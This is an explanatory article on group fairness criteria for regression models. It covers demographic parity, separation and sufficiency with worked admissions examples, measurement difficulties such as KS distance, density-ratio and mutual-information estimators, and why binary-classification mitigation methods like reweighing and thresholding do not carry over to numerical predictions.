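# Group fairness in regression: why methods for yes/no decisions do not transfer, and what a fair regressor looks like

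## Background: binary decisions, numerical predictions and group comparisons

Group fairness is the part of algorithmic fairness that compares a predictive model's outputs and errors across groups of people. A sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, defines the groups. Most research in the area deals with binary classifiers, which return one of two answers, such as admit or reject. A regressor instead returns a number, such as a grade, a price or a year's medical costs. Researchers in fair regression study which notions of fairness still make sense for a regressor and how much accuracy the model loses by meeting them.

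A university admissions office could use either a classifier or a regressor. A classifier takes an application (school grades, test scores and so on) and returns "admit" or "reject". A regressor takes the same application and returns a predicted average grade for the first year, such as 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The office can turn the regressor into a classifier by setting a threshold, for example by admitting everyone whose predicted grade is above 2.5. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes this as a common way to build a classifier.

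### Loss and ordinary training

Choosing between models requires a loss, a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. For the classifier, the loss only has to cover four cases, since the office can admit or reject a student who would pass the first year, and admit or reject one who would fail. The simplest loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct decision. The best classifier then admits an applicant whenever the chance of passing is above one half. If admitting a student who would fail has a larger loss than rejecting one who would pass, the threshold rises above one half.

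A regressor is almost never exactly right, so its loss has to reflect how far off it was. Suppose the model predicts 3.0 and the student earns 2.4. The residual, which is the outcome minus the prediction, is −0.6. It is negative because the model predicted too high. The absolute error is 0.6 and the squared error is 0.36. Averaging the squared errors over many students gives the mean squared error, or MSE. Absolute and squared errors both discard the sign, so two groups can have the same MSE even if the model consistently predicts too high for one and too low for the other.

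The choice of loss also changes which prediction is best. If three students with identical applications go on to earn 3.6, 3.2 and 1.0, the model still has to predict the same number for all three. Squared error is lowest at their mean, 2.6, because squaring gives the one large miss much more weight, while absolute error is lowest at their median, 3.2.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), collects past applications x₁, …, xₙ with the grades y₁, …, yₙ that followed, and picks from some family of models the f with the lowest average loss:

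(1/n) · [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

With squared error, enough data and a flexible enough family, the result approaches the average outcome among people with the same features, E[Y | X = x]. The ERM objective doesn't refer to groups, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If 90 percent of students belong to a group with an MSE of 0.2 and the other 10 percent have an MSE of 0.6, the overall MSE is 0.24. A change that lowers the large group's MSE to 0.18 and raises the small group's to 0.7 reduces the overall MSE to 0.232, so ERM would select it.

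Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data usually does not help. *Classification* explains that many features that each correlate only slightly with group membership can together predict it well, so a model trained without the attribute can learn much the same function as one trained with it.

### Three criteria for a yes/no decision

Suppose the office tests its classifier on 200 past students who all enrolled, so it already knows who passed. The figures are invented.

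| Group | First-year result | Classifier admits | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| A | Failed | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| B | Passed | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| B | Failed | 14 | 56 | 70 |

Demographic parity requires the same admission rate in each group. The classifier fails this test because it admits 56 of the 100 students in group A and 38 of the 100 in group B. The ratio of the two rates, 0.68, would also fall short of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's.

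*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds to machine learning. This criterion requires that decisions not depend on group among people with the same true outcome. Among students who passed, the classifier admits 48 of 60 in group A and 24 of 30 in group B, so the true positive rate is 80 percent in both. Among students who failed, it admits 8 of 40 in group A and 14 of 70 in group B, so the false positive rate is 20 percent in both. Because both rates match, equalized odds holds exactly. The general criterion, which applies to outcomes of any kind, is called separation.

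Calibration by group instead starts from the prediction. If a model gives students a 70 percent chance of passing, then 70 percent of them should pass in each group. A yes/no classifier gives no percentage, so the test is whether students who receive the same decision are equally likely to pass in both groups. Here they are not. Of the admitted students, 48 of 56 passed in group A (86 percent) but only 24 of 38 in group B (63 percent). Of the rejected students, 27 percent in group A would have passed, against 10 percent in group B. The general condition, called sufficiency, is that outcomes do not depend on group among people with the same prediction. It is very slightly weaker than calibration, since a score that satisfies it may still need relabelling to be calibrated.

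It is no accident that the example meets one criterion and fails the other two. Write p for the share of a group that passes, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The share of admitted students who pass is then

TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)).

With the rates fixed at 80 and 20 percent, only p can vary. It is 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so the formula gives 0.48/0.56 and 0.24/0.38, the 86 and 63 percent above. *Classification* proves that, in general, equalized odds and sufficiency cannot both hold when pass rates differ between groups and the classifier wrongly admits anyone. Demographic parity conflicts with sufficiency whenever outcomes differ by group. It also conflicts with separation if the predictions are at all informative about the outcome, though the proof of this second conflict requires a binary outcome.

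Someone therefore has to choose a criterion, and each has its critics. Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. It allows an admissions office to select carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as it admits the same percentage of each. It also rules out the perfect classifier, which in the table would admit 60 students from one group and 30 from the other. The usual defence is that the groups have an equal claim to places, regardless of their recorded outcomes. A related objection to equalized odds is that the recorded outcomes may result from past injustice, which would make them a poor measure of who deserved what.

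The most accurate model will generally have different error rates in groups with different pass rates, so equalized odds can require less accurate predictions for some group than the model could make. But requiring sufficiency may change very little, because ordinary training tends to satisfy it approximately, provided that the features reveal group membership. When Hardt and colleagues compared lending rules on US credit scores, a single threshold for everyone earned more than equalized odds, and demographic parity earned less than either.

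### Where an intervention can act

To make a model meet one of these criteria, developers can change the data (pre-processing), the training objective (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing).

Pre-processing transforms the records before training. The office might replace the application features with a version that carries no information about group. Any fixed model trained only on those features will then satisfy demographic parity, so whoever trains it need not think about fairness.

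In-processing keeps the data unchanged and adds a constraint or a penalty to the average loss, so that training balances accuracy against, for example, a smaller gap in admission rates. Because training optimises both at once, this can give the best accuracy for a given level of fairness. However, it requires access to the raw data and the training code, and a technique designed for one family of models often does not work for another.

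Post-processing adjusts an existing model. Hardt and colleagues start from a score and set a separate threshold for each group, with some randomisation where no pair of thresholds gives matching error rates. They proved that adjusting the best possible score in this way gives the best possible classifier under equalized odds. The method works on a black box and needs no retraining. The common objection is that it uses group membership openly, so two applicants with the same score but from different groups can get different decisions.

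### When the output is a number

In many applications the decision is an amount. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, mention how much to lend someone on a credit card or home loan and how much to charge for insurance. In several US health insurance markets, a formula predicts each member's spending and adjusts the insurer's payment to match, so there are no accept or reject decisions to count. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, give the example of people with mental health and substance use disorders who cost $10,000 a year on average while the formula predicts $8,000. The insurer is therefore underpaid by an average of $2,000 for each of these members (the average residual), which gives it a reason to design plans that discourage them from joining.

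Even when the final decision is yes or no, the model behind it often produces a score. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, point out that decision makers in hiring, admissions and lending typically work with estimates of job success, first-year grades or default risk, and make the final decision themselves. A fair classifier could recommend a decision directly, but they argue that practitioners often resist such tools because a recommended decision limits their autonomy, while a score or ranking does not. They cite Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), who interviewed 27 public-sector machine learning practitioners in five OECD countries for *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*. Those interviews are decent evidence about public agencies but rather weak evidence about banks or employers, though the widespread use of credit scores suggests that they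 prefer scores too.

A default score is a number that predicts a yes/no outcome, whereas a grade or a medical bill is itself a numerical outcome. Predicting a numerical outcome departs further from the table above, because the true outcomes do not fall into two classes whose mistakes one can count.

### A short history

The earliest formal work on the subject was about predicting grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service in the 1960s. Cleary called a test biased for or against a group if a regression line common to all students consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for that group. In present terms, the group's average residual is not zero. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little sign of bias, though later,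 larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' college grades.

In the 1970s researchers shifted their attention from predicting grades to selecting people. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and by 1976 Petersen and Novick had considered what is now called equalized odds. Research then nearly stopped, partly because nobody could say which of the competing definitions to prefer. Computer scientists took up the subject again around 2011 and mostly studied classification.

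Research on fair regression resumed more slowly. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) fitted linear regressions under constraints on each group's average prediction or average residual. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, designed fairness penalties that keep linear and logistic regression easy to solve. Agarwal and colleagues (2019) developed algorithms for a much wider range of models and losses that enforce either demographic parity or a cap on each group's loss.

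Two 2020 papers, *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet), independently derived the most accurate regressor that satisfies demographic parity. Both used optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another while moving probability mass as little as possible. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) focused instead on group utility disparity, the gap in how well a regressor serves different groups.

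*FairReweighing* (2025), which proposes a way to reweight training data for regression, describes most existing fairness measures for regressors as adaptations of formulas meant for classifiers. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, call full demographic parity natural in classification but often too restrictive in regression, and require it only at chosen points of the distribution. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, instead let the groups' predictions differ everywhere, up to a tolerance that the user sets.

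## What the binary criteria become when the prediction is a number

Demographic parity, separation and sufficiency keep their formal definitions when a model predicts a number. Here S is the prediction, Y is the true outcome and G is the group, while ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". For a regressor that predicts exam marks out of 100, the criteria are as follows.

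- Independence (another name for demographic parity), S ⊥ G: predicted marks have the same distribution in every group.
- Separation, S ⊥ G | Y: among students who earned the same mark, predicted marks have the same distribution in every group.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ G | S: among students with the same predicted mark, earned marks have the same distribution in every group.

As in classification, a perfect regressor violates independence if the groups earn different marks, but it always satisfies separation and sufficiency. A regressor that predicts 50 for everyone satisfies independence and separation, but violates sufficiency if the groups earn different marks.

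These definitions require much more of a regressor than of a classifier. For the admissions classifier, independence meant that the admission rate was equal across groups, and separation meant that two error rates were. For predicted marks, independence means that the share of students predicted to score above a cutoff is equal across groups, for every possible cutoff. Separation requires the same among students with the same actual mark, for every possible mark. Sufficiency requires that, among students with the same predicted mark, actual marks have the same distribution in each group.

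### One acceptance rate becomes a whole distribution

Suppose predicted marks are uniformly distributed from 40 to 60 in group A and from 20 to 80 in group B. Both groups have a mean of 50, but the share of each group above a cutoff depends heavily on the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Group A above it | Group B above it | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| 40 | 100% | 67% | 33 |
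| 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60 | 0% | 33% | 33 |
| 65 | 0% | 25% | 25 |

An auditor who compares the means or the pass rates at 50 finds no gap. But if a college gives scholarships to everyone with a predicted mark above 65 and requires remedial classes for everyone below 35, only group B students receive either. Steinberg and colleagues criticise mean-based measures because such measures can miss a difference in spread that still harms people.

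Full parity requires a gap of zero at every cutoff. The usual measure of how far a regressor falls short is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions:

KS = max over t of | P(S ≤ t | A) − P(S ≤ t | B) |

In the example, the KS distance is 1/3, reached at cutoffs of 40 and 60. A KS distance of zero implies equal means and parity at every cutoff, but neither equal means nor parity at one cutoff implies a KS distance of zero.

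The main argument for full parity is that whoever builds the regressor often does not choose the cutoff, and a KS distance of zero guarantees parity at every cutoff. But many real fairness concerns involve only a few cutoffs or quantiles. Charpentier and colleagues mention the EU and UK pay transparency rules, under which employers report medians and quartiles, and US lending audits, which compare approval and denial rates. A rule about a quantile can be equivalent to a rule about a cutoff, because if a quarter of each group is above 65, then 65 is each group's upper quartile. In the example, the medians match but the upper quartiles are 55 and 65, so a report of medians and quartiles would show a difference that does not appear in the means.

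The KS distance has two limitations. It compares proportions of people and ignores how far apart their predictions are, so if everyone in group A gets 50.0 and everyone in group B gets 50.1, it takes its maximum value of 1. It is also almost never zero in a sample, even when the regressor satisfies independence exactly. With 100 students in each group, such a regressor would have an average KS distance of about 0.12.

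The name can also mislead. *FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) lists the KS criterion among those in common use, but its formula takes the largest gap over all sets of predictions, not just over cutoffs, which is the total variation distance. In the example, the interval from 40 to 60 contains all of group A and a third of group B, so the total variation distance is 2/3, twice the KS distance. Both distances are zero in the same cases, but with a tolerance of 0.4, this regressor would pass under KS and fail under total variation.

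### Almost nobody shares an exact outcome

An auditor can use everyone's prediction to check independence. Separation requires comparing people from different groups who have the same outcome, and if marks have decimals, perhaps only one student in the dataset earned 61.37, which leaves nobody in another group to compare them with. Berk and colleagues gave this as the reason equalized odds is so difficult to check for a regressor, even though its definition covers numerical outcomes. Sufficiency has the same problem because it requires comparing people with the same prediction.

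More data does not solve this on its own. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful all-purpose test of conditional independence exists. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the distribution, when conditional independence holds, it will also detect a real violation at most 5 percent of the time, at any sample size. It therefore does no better than flagging regressors at random. The theorem requires only the conditioning variable to be continuous, so it covers both separation and sufficiency even though the group label is discrete. Independence can still be tested, because an auditor can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled data show as large a KS distance as the real data.

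The difficulty is that distributions can change erratically with the conditioning variable. If predictions could behave one way for students who earned 61.37 and quite differently for those who earned 61.38, then no observed difference between neighbouring students would prove anything about group. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) shows that testing becomes possible once we rule out such jumps. That assumption seems reasonable for exam marks, but the data cannot confirm it.

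If the distributions are smooth, the natural approach is to put similar outcomes into bins and compare the groups within each bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies a test that shuffles labels only within bins. Finer bins bring the test closer to the true criterion but leave fewer people in each. An earlier version by Kim and colleagues used about n^(2/5) bins for n people, which for 2,000 students is about 21 bins of 95. Chen and colleagues found that much smaller bins can work if the analyst chooses them after looking at the conditioning variable. With smooth distributions, even bins of two people reduce the test's power by at most a constant factor. The test can detect a violation but does not measure how large it is.

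Binning to measure the size of a violation is riskier, because coarse bins can show violations that do not exist. Suppose that in a bin covering marks from 50 to 60, group A's students all earned 52 and group B's all earned 58. A perfect regressor predicts 52 and 58, so the auditor sees a gap of 6 marks even though the regressor satisfies separation exactly. One-mark bins would mostly remove the problem, but if 200 of 2,000 students belong to group B, a hundred such bins contain on average two of them each, too few to measure a gap reliably.

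Binning the predictions can hide a violation instead. With two bins, below 50 and above 50, the uniform example satisfies independence perfectly. (Some training methods also discretise predictions, in order to reuse algorithms for classification.)

### Comparing similar pairs

Berk and colleagues replaced the bins with weights. They compare each person i in one group with each person j in the other, and give the pair a weight d(yᵢ, yⱼ) that shrinks as the outcomes move apart. With n₁ and n₂ people in the groups and predictions sᵢ and sⱼ, their two penalties are

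group penalty = [ (1 / n₁n₂) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (sᵢ − sⱼ) ]²

individual penalty = (1 / n₁n₂) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

The two penalties differ only in that the group penalty squares after summing and the individual penalty squares before. Suppose each group has one student who earned 30 and one who earned 70. The regressor predicts 40 and 60 for the students in group A, and 30 and 70 for those in group B. Set d to 1 for equal outcomes and 0 for outcomes 40 marks apart, so that only the differences between students with equal outcomes count. These are +10 and −10, which cancel, so the group penalty is zero even though separation fails at both outcomes. The individual penalty is (100 + 100) / 4 = 50.

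If d is constant, the group penalty does not depend on the outcomes, and it is zero exactly when the groups' mean predictions are equal. Like any comparison of means, it then misses other differences between the groups' distributions of predictions.

The individual penalty has the opposite fault, since it can be large even when separation holds. Suppose that among students who earned 50, predictions have a standard deviation of 5 and the same distribution in both groups. If we draw one student at random from each group, the squared difference between their predictions averages 2 × 25 = 50. The penalty therefore grows with ordinary imprecision as well as with group differences, and the easiest way to reduce it is to make everyone's predictions more alike. A constant regressor makes both penalties zero. In Berk and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the models approached the best constant prediction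 on all six datasets as the fairness weight grew.

### Predicting the group from the prediction

Steinberg and colleagues wanted to measure the full criteria, without bins and without reducing everything to means. They start from the ratio of the two groups' densities at a prediction s, p(s | A) / p(s | B), which is 1 everywhere if independence holds. Estimating the densities themselves is hard, especially after conditioning on an outcome. But Bayes' rule gives

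p(s | A) = P(A | s) · p(s) / P(A)

and the same for group B. Dividing one by the other cancels p(s):

p(s | A) / p(s | B) = [ P(A | s) / P(B | s) ] · [ P(B) / P(A) ]

The right-hand side contains only probabilities of belonging to a group. The auditor can estimate P(A | s) by training an ordinary classifier to predict people's group from the regressor's output, and can estimate P(A) by counting. The same steps with the outcome y included give the ratio for separation:

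p(s | y, A) / p(s | y, B) = [ P(A | s, y) / P(B | s, y) ] · [ P(B | y) / P(A | y) ]

This needs two classifiers, one that uses both the prediction and the outcome and one that uses the outcome alone. The ratio differs from 1 only where the prediction adds information about group beyond the outcome. For sufficiency, the second classifier uses the prediction alone. In each case the auditor averages the ratio over everyone in the data. The method needs only predictions, outcomes and group labels, so it works on a black box and even on decisions made by people.

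The average ratio depends on which group the auditor puts in the numerator, as the uniform example shows. With groups of equal size, predictions between 40 and 60 are three times as dense in group A as in group B, so the ratio is 3 in that range and 0 elsewhere. Two thirds of all students are in that range, so the average is 2. With group B in the numerator, the ratio is 1/3 in that range and infinite outside it, so the average is infinite. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one person whose ratio has a tiny denominator can dominate the estimate.

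Their second measure uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If H(G) is the entropy (the uncertainty) of the group label and H(G | S) is what remains once the prediction is known, then

normalised measure for independence = [ H(G) − H(G | S) ] / H(G)

The measure runs from 0, where predictions carry no information about group, to 1, where they determine it. In the uniform example, H(G) is 1 bit. A prediction between 40 and 60 leaves a 75 percent chance of group A, or 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and any other prediction leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.54 bits, so the measure is 0.46. The order of the groups no longer matters, and the measure extends to more than two groups.

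Separation and sufficiency have conditional versions:

separation = [ H(G | Y) − H(G | S, Y) ] / H(G | Y)

sufficiency = [ H(G | S) − H(G | S, Y) ] / H(G | S)

The auditor estimates these by averaging logarithms of the same classifiers' probabilities. For separation, the numerator is the average of log [ P(g | s, y) / P(g | y) ], where g is each person's actual group.

Conditional mutual information is zero exactly when separation holds. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves that a small value also limits the average covariance that any bounded check could find between predictions and group among people with the same outcome. A value of 0.02 (in natural-log units) caps that covariance at 0.2 on a normalised scale. Xu's estimator counts frequencies, which works only when outcomes and groups are discrete. Continuous outcomes require an additional model of the densities or an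 approximate bound. The measures of Steinberg and colleagues also require discrete groups, but *FairReweighing* extends their mutual-information measure to attributes such as age by predicting the attribute with a probabilistic regressor.

### Four simulated cases

Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the measures respond as they should by simulating 1,000 people at a time, with outcomes distributed uniformly between −10 and 10 and about 70 percent of people in one group. Their mock predictions were the outcomes plus random noise. They then shifted one group's predictions, shifted one group's outcomes, or made one group's predictions noisier.

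| Simulated case | Average ratio: independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Normalised information: independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Shifted predictions | 4.49 | 9.71 | 6.91 | 0.271 | 0.890 | 0.847 |
| Shifted outcomes | 1.01 | 6.36 | 10.03 | −0.015 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Different noise | 1.17 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.258 |

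The slightly negative values are estimation error, since true mutual information cannot be negative. When only the outcomes differ, independence holds almost perfectly while the other two criteria fail badly. A classifier that used predictions and outcomes together could identify the group with 99 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each group). The case with different noise justifies the extra work. Neither group's predictions are systematically too high or too low, so comparing means would show little, but the separation measure is 0.324.

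Steinberg and colleagues also tested the measures on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, using a linear model with Berk and colleagues' group penalty. As they increased the weight on the penalty, the average ratio for separation reached its fair value earlier than the information measure did. They again attributed this to averaging, because a model that was clearly unfair to both groups in equal amounts could have an average ratio near 1. They preferred mutual information, which they found numerically steadier and easier to interpret.

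### Changing the estimator reorders the models

Both measures are only as reliable as the classifiers used to compute them. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, tested how much the choice of classifier affects the ratio measure. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets: grades at law schools (about 20,000 records), crime in US communities (2,000) and medical insurance charges (1,300). They scored every model's fairness several times, changing only the classifier that predicts group, and compared the resulting rankings with Spearman correlations. A correlation of 1 means two classifiers produce the same ranking, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

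The table compares plain logistic regression with three alternatives. Lasso is logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and the kernel versions can fit curved relationships.

| Criterion | Alternative classifier | Law school | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Lasso | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Independence | Gaussian kernel | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Independence | Polynomial kernel | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
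| Separation | Lasso | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Separation | Gaussian kernel | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Separation | Polynomial kernel | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Sufficiency | Lasso | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sufficiency | Gaussian kernel | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Sufficiency | Polynomial kernel | −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.37 |

On the insurance data, the models that look fairest when independence is measured with plain logistic regression tend to look least fair when it is measured with a Gaussian kernel. Methods that fit the density ratio directly, without a classifier, did not resolve this disagreement. One of them, least-squares importance fitting, had correlations with logistic regression of −0.45, −0.45 and −0.12 for sufficiency.

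The individual figures need some caution. With only 22 models, a correlation smaller than about 0.4 in either direction is hard to distinguish from zero. The paper also gives two values for the correlation between logistic regression and the polynomial kernel for separation on the crime data, −0.07 in one table and 0.69 in another. But the general finding does not depend on any one pair, and the rankings are a problem even if they are unrelated rather than opposed.

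Almajed and colleagues trace part of the problem to extreme probabilities. If a classifier's probability for one person rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, that person's odds rise from 999 to 9,999. For one ridge regression model on the crime data, 112 communities had probabilities above 0.999, and the independence score was 79.78, where 1 is fair. Capping the probabilities, without changing the model's predictions, reduced the score to 46.17 with a cap of 0.999, 8.19 with a cap of 0.99, and 0.94 with a cap of 0.9.

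Extreme probabilities arise when the groups barely overlap. To test this, Almajed and colleagues generated 40 datasets in which the gap between two normal distributions grew steadily from 0 to 3.9 standard deviations. For independence, the correlation between logistic regression and the polynomial kernel was 0.94 across the ten datasets with the most overlap and −0.12 across the ten with the least. Capping probabilities at 0.99 raised the second correlation to 0.98. On the real datasets, the cap had mixed effects. It lowered the correlation between the two kernel methods from 0.10 to −0.21 on the law school data, so extreme probabilities cannot be the only cause of disagreement between methods.

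One candidate is the shape of the classifier. In the uniform example, plain logistic regression can only estimate a probability of belonging to group A that steadily rises or falls with the predicted mark. Since the groups have the same mean, the best fit is a flat line at 50 percent. The estimated ratio is then 1 everywhere and the estimated information is 0, so a regressor with a KS distance of 1/3 passes as perfectly fair. Steinberg and colleagues used a curved classifier, which avoids this problem. Because logistic regression and lasso share this limitation, their close agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Logistic regression did track the true values well in the 40 simulated datasets, but those contained normal distributions with equal spread, for which its straight-line form is correct.

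A single density-ratio score is therefore not good evidence in an audit that one regressor is fairer than another. A company could try several classifiers and report the one that favours its model. An auditor should at least fix the classifier in advance, repeat the calculation with a few others, and publish how well each predicts group on new data, because a score near 1 may only mean that the classifier was poor. For independence, the auditor has little reason to use a classifier, since they can calculate the KS distance directly.

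Almajed and colleagues did not test the mutual-information version. It should be less vulnerable to extreme probabilities, since raising the probability of the correct class from 0.999 to 0.9999 changes its logarithm by less than 0.001. But a classifier that gives the correct class a probability near zero can distort the estimate, and a linear classifier would still miss the uniform example.

### Competing definitions

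Even with a perfect estimator, researchers would still have to choose which metric to estimate. In November 2025, *FairReweighing* reported no consensus on how to define fairness metrics for regression, and Hu and colleagues wrote that the field has no universally adopted metric. They list four in common use: parity of whole distributions, parity of predictions among people on the same side of a threshold, equal average error, and equalized odds after binning. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) proposes another set, which compares the groups' probability distributions under each of the three criteria.

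Papers sometimes use the same name for different requirements. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) defines statistical parity for regression by the KS distance, as most papers do. But its "equalized odds" for regression is the largest gap between groups in a performance measure such as MSE, which is a gap in loss and not a form of separation. Since MSE ignores the direction of errors, a regressor that predicts 5 marks too high for everyone in group A and 5 too low for everyone in group B meets this definition exactly, even though students from different groups who earned the same mark get predictions 10 marks apart.

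## Why methods for yes/no decisions break, and which can be rebuilt

Methods for making a classifier fair mostly change the cutoff that turns a score into a decision, the labels in the training data, or the weight of each training example. A regressor that predicts grades has no cutoff, no labels to flip and few outcomes that occur more than once. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) notes that many classification techniques do not extend in a straightforward way to continuous outcomes. Some methods are harder to adapt than others.

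### What the binary methods need

Post-processing needs a cutoff, which a regressor doesn't have. Hardt and colleagues' method sets a separate threshold for each group, but a regressor outputs the number itself, such as a predicted grade of 3.1. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, describes a popular implementation of this method in the open-source library Fairlearn. The implementation accepts a regressor's predictions as input, and real-valued scores give it more thresholds to choose from. But its output is still yes or no, so an admissions office could use it to decide which students to admit but not to produce fairer predicted grades.

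Relabelling switches some training labels to their opposites, so it needs labels that have opposites. In the admissions example, 60 of the 100 students in group A passed and 30 of the 100 in group B. A developer could change 15 passes in group A to fails and 15 fails in group B to passes, so that each group has 45 passes, and then train as usual. A grade of 2.4 has no opposite, so the developer would have to decide whose grades to change, in which direction and by how much.

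Reweighing needs counts. This algorithm, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, leaves the labels alone and gives each person in group a with outcome y the weight

W(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is the share who have it. In the admissions data, each group has half of the 200 students, and 45 percent of all students passed.

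| Group | Result | Students | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed | 60 | 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.75 | 45 |
| A | Failed | 40 | 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.20 = 1.375 | 55 |
| B | Passed | 30 | 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15 = 1.5 | 45 |
| B | Failed | 70 | 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.35 = 0.786 | 55 |

After weighting, the pass rate is 45 percent in both groups, so group and outcome are independent in the training data.

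Now suppose the grade averages are recorded to several decimals, and no two students share one. If a student in group A has an average of 2.417, then P(y) is 1/200, and P(a, y) is also 1/200 because the only student with that average is in group A. The two cancel, so the student's weight is P(a), which is 0.5. Every student gets the same weight, so reweighing has no effect.

When the groups differ in size, this weighting makes the imbalance worse. If 180 of the 200 students are in group A, the weights are 0.9 in group A and 0.1 in group B, which gives the groups total weights of 162 and 2. The larger group then counts 81 times as much as the smaller one, up from 9 times without the weights.

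In-processing methods also struggle to enforce separation, and Chi and colleagues call it intractable to align the groups explicitly at every value of a continuous outcome. Software also treats classification and regression differently. Fairlearn's user guide for version 0.7.0, *Mitigation*, listed demographic parity and equalized odds as constraints for binary classifiers, but its only constraint for regression was a cap on each group's loss.

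### Turning the number into a label

Converting the outcome into a yes/no label before training, such as "average above 2.5", lets every binary method work as written, but it discards most of the information. An average of 2.49 gets the same label as 0.8 and the opposite label from 2.51. And when the decision is an amount, such as a payment to an insurer, a label like "costs more than $5,000" is not enough to determine it.

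The choice of cutoff also changes how unfair a model appears. The best-known example is UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Answering "no" for everyone would be right for almost nine in ten women. A standard logistic regression was 85 percent accurate overall, 91.4 percent for Black people and 92.7 percent for women. Much of this apparent advantage for the lower-income groups comes from the cutoff.

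Ding and colleagues traced the records to their source and rebuilt a nearly identical dataset with actual incomes. They varied the cutoff from $6,000 to about $70,000, and at each one they trained a model made of decision trees and applied one pre-processing, one in-processing and one post-processing method. The model's accuracy and its gaps in positive predictions and true positive rates all varied substantially with the cutoff. Removing either gap reduced accuracy much more at a cutoff near $25,000 than at one near $50,000, so the standard benchmark understated how much accuracy would be lost at a cutoff near the median. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cutoff changed. At high cutoffs, so few people had a positive label that the methods were hard to compare on that gap.

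Researchers can choose a cutoff that makes the test demanding or one that flatters their method. *FETA* (2022), which develops fairness methods for neural networks, chose a demanding income cutoff of $30,000 because earlier experiments had found the most severe unfairness around there. It is better to report results at many cutoffs. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) studied whether anonymising data affects fairness, and cut income at every decile from the 10th to the 90th percentile. It reported that anonymisation consistently worsened group fairness, which is much more convincing than a result at $50,000 alone. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) split Adult into three classes by income and education, and found that reducing them to an arbitrary yes/no label could hide or exaggerate disparities.

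A cutoff on the prediction causes similar problems. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the decision threshold moved the gap in false positive rates towards zero and the gap in false negative rates towards one.

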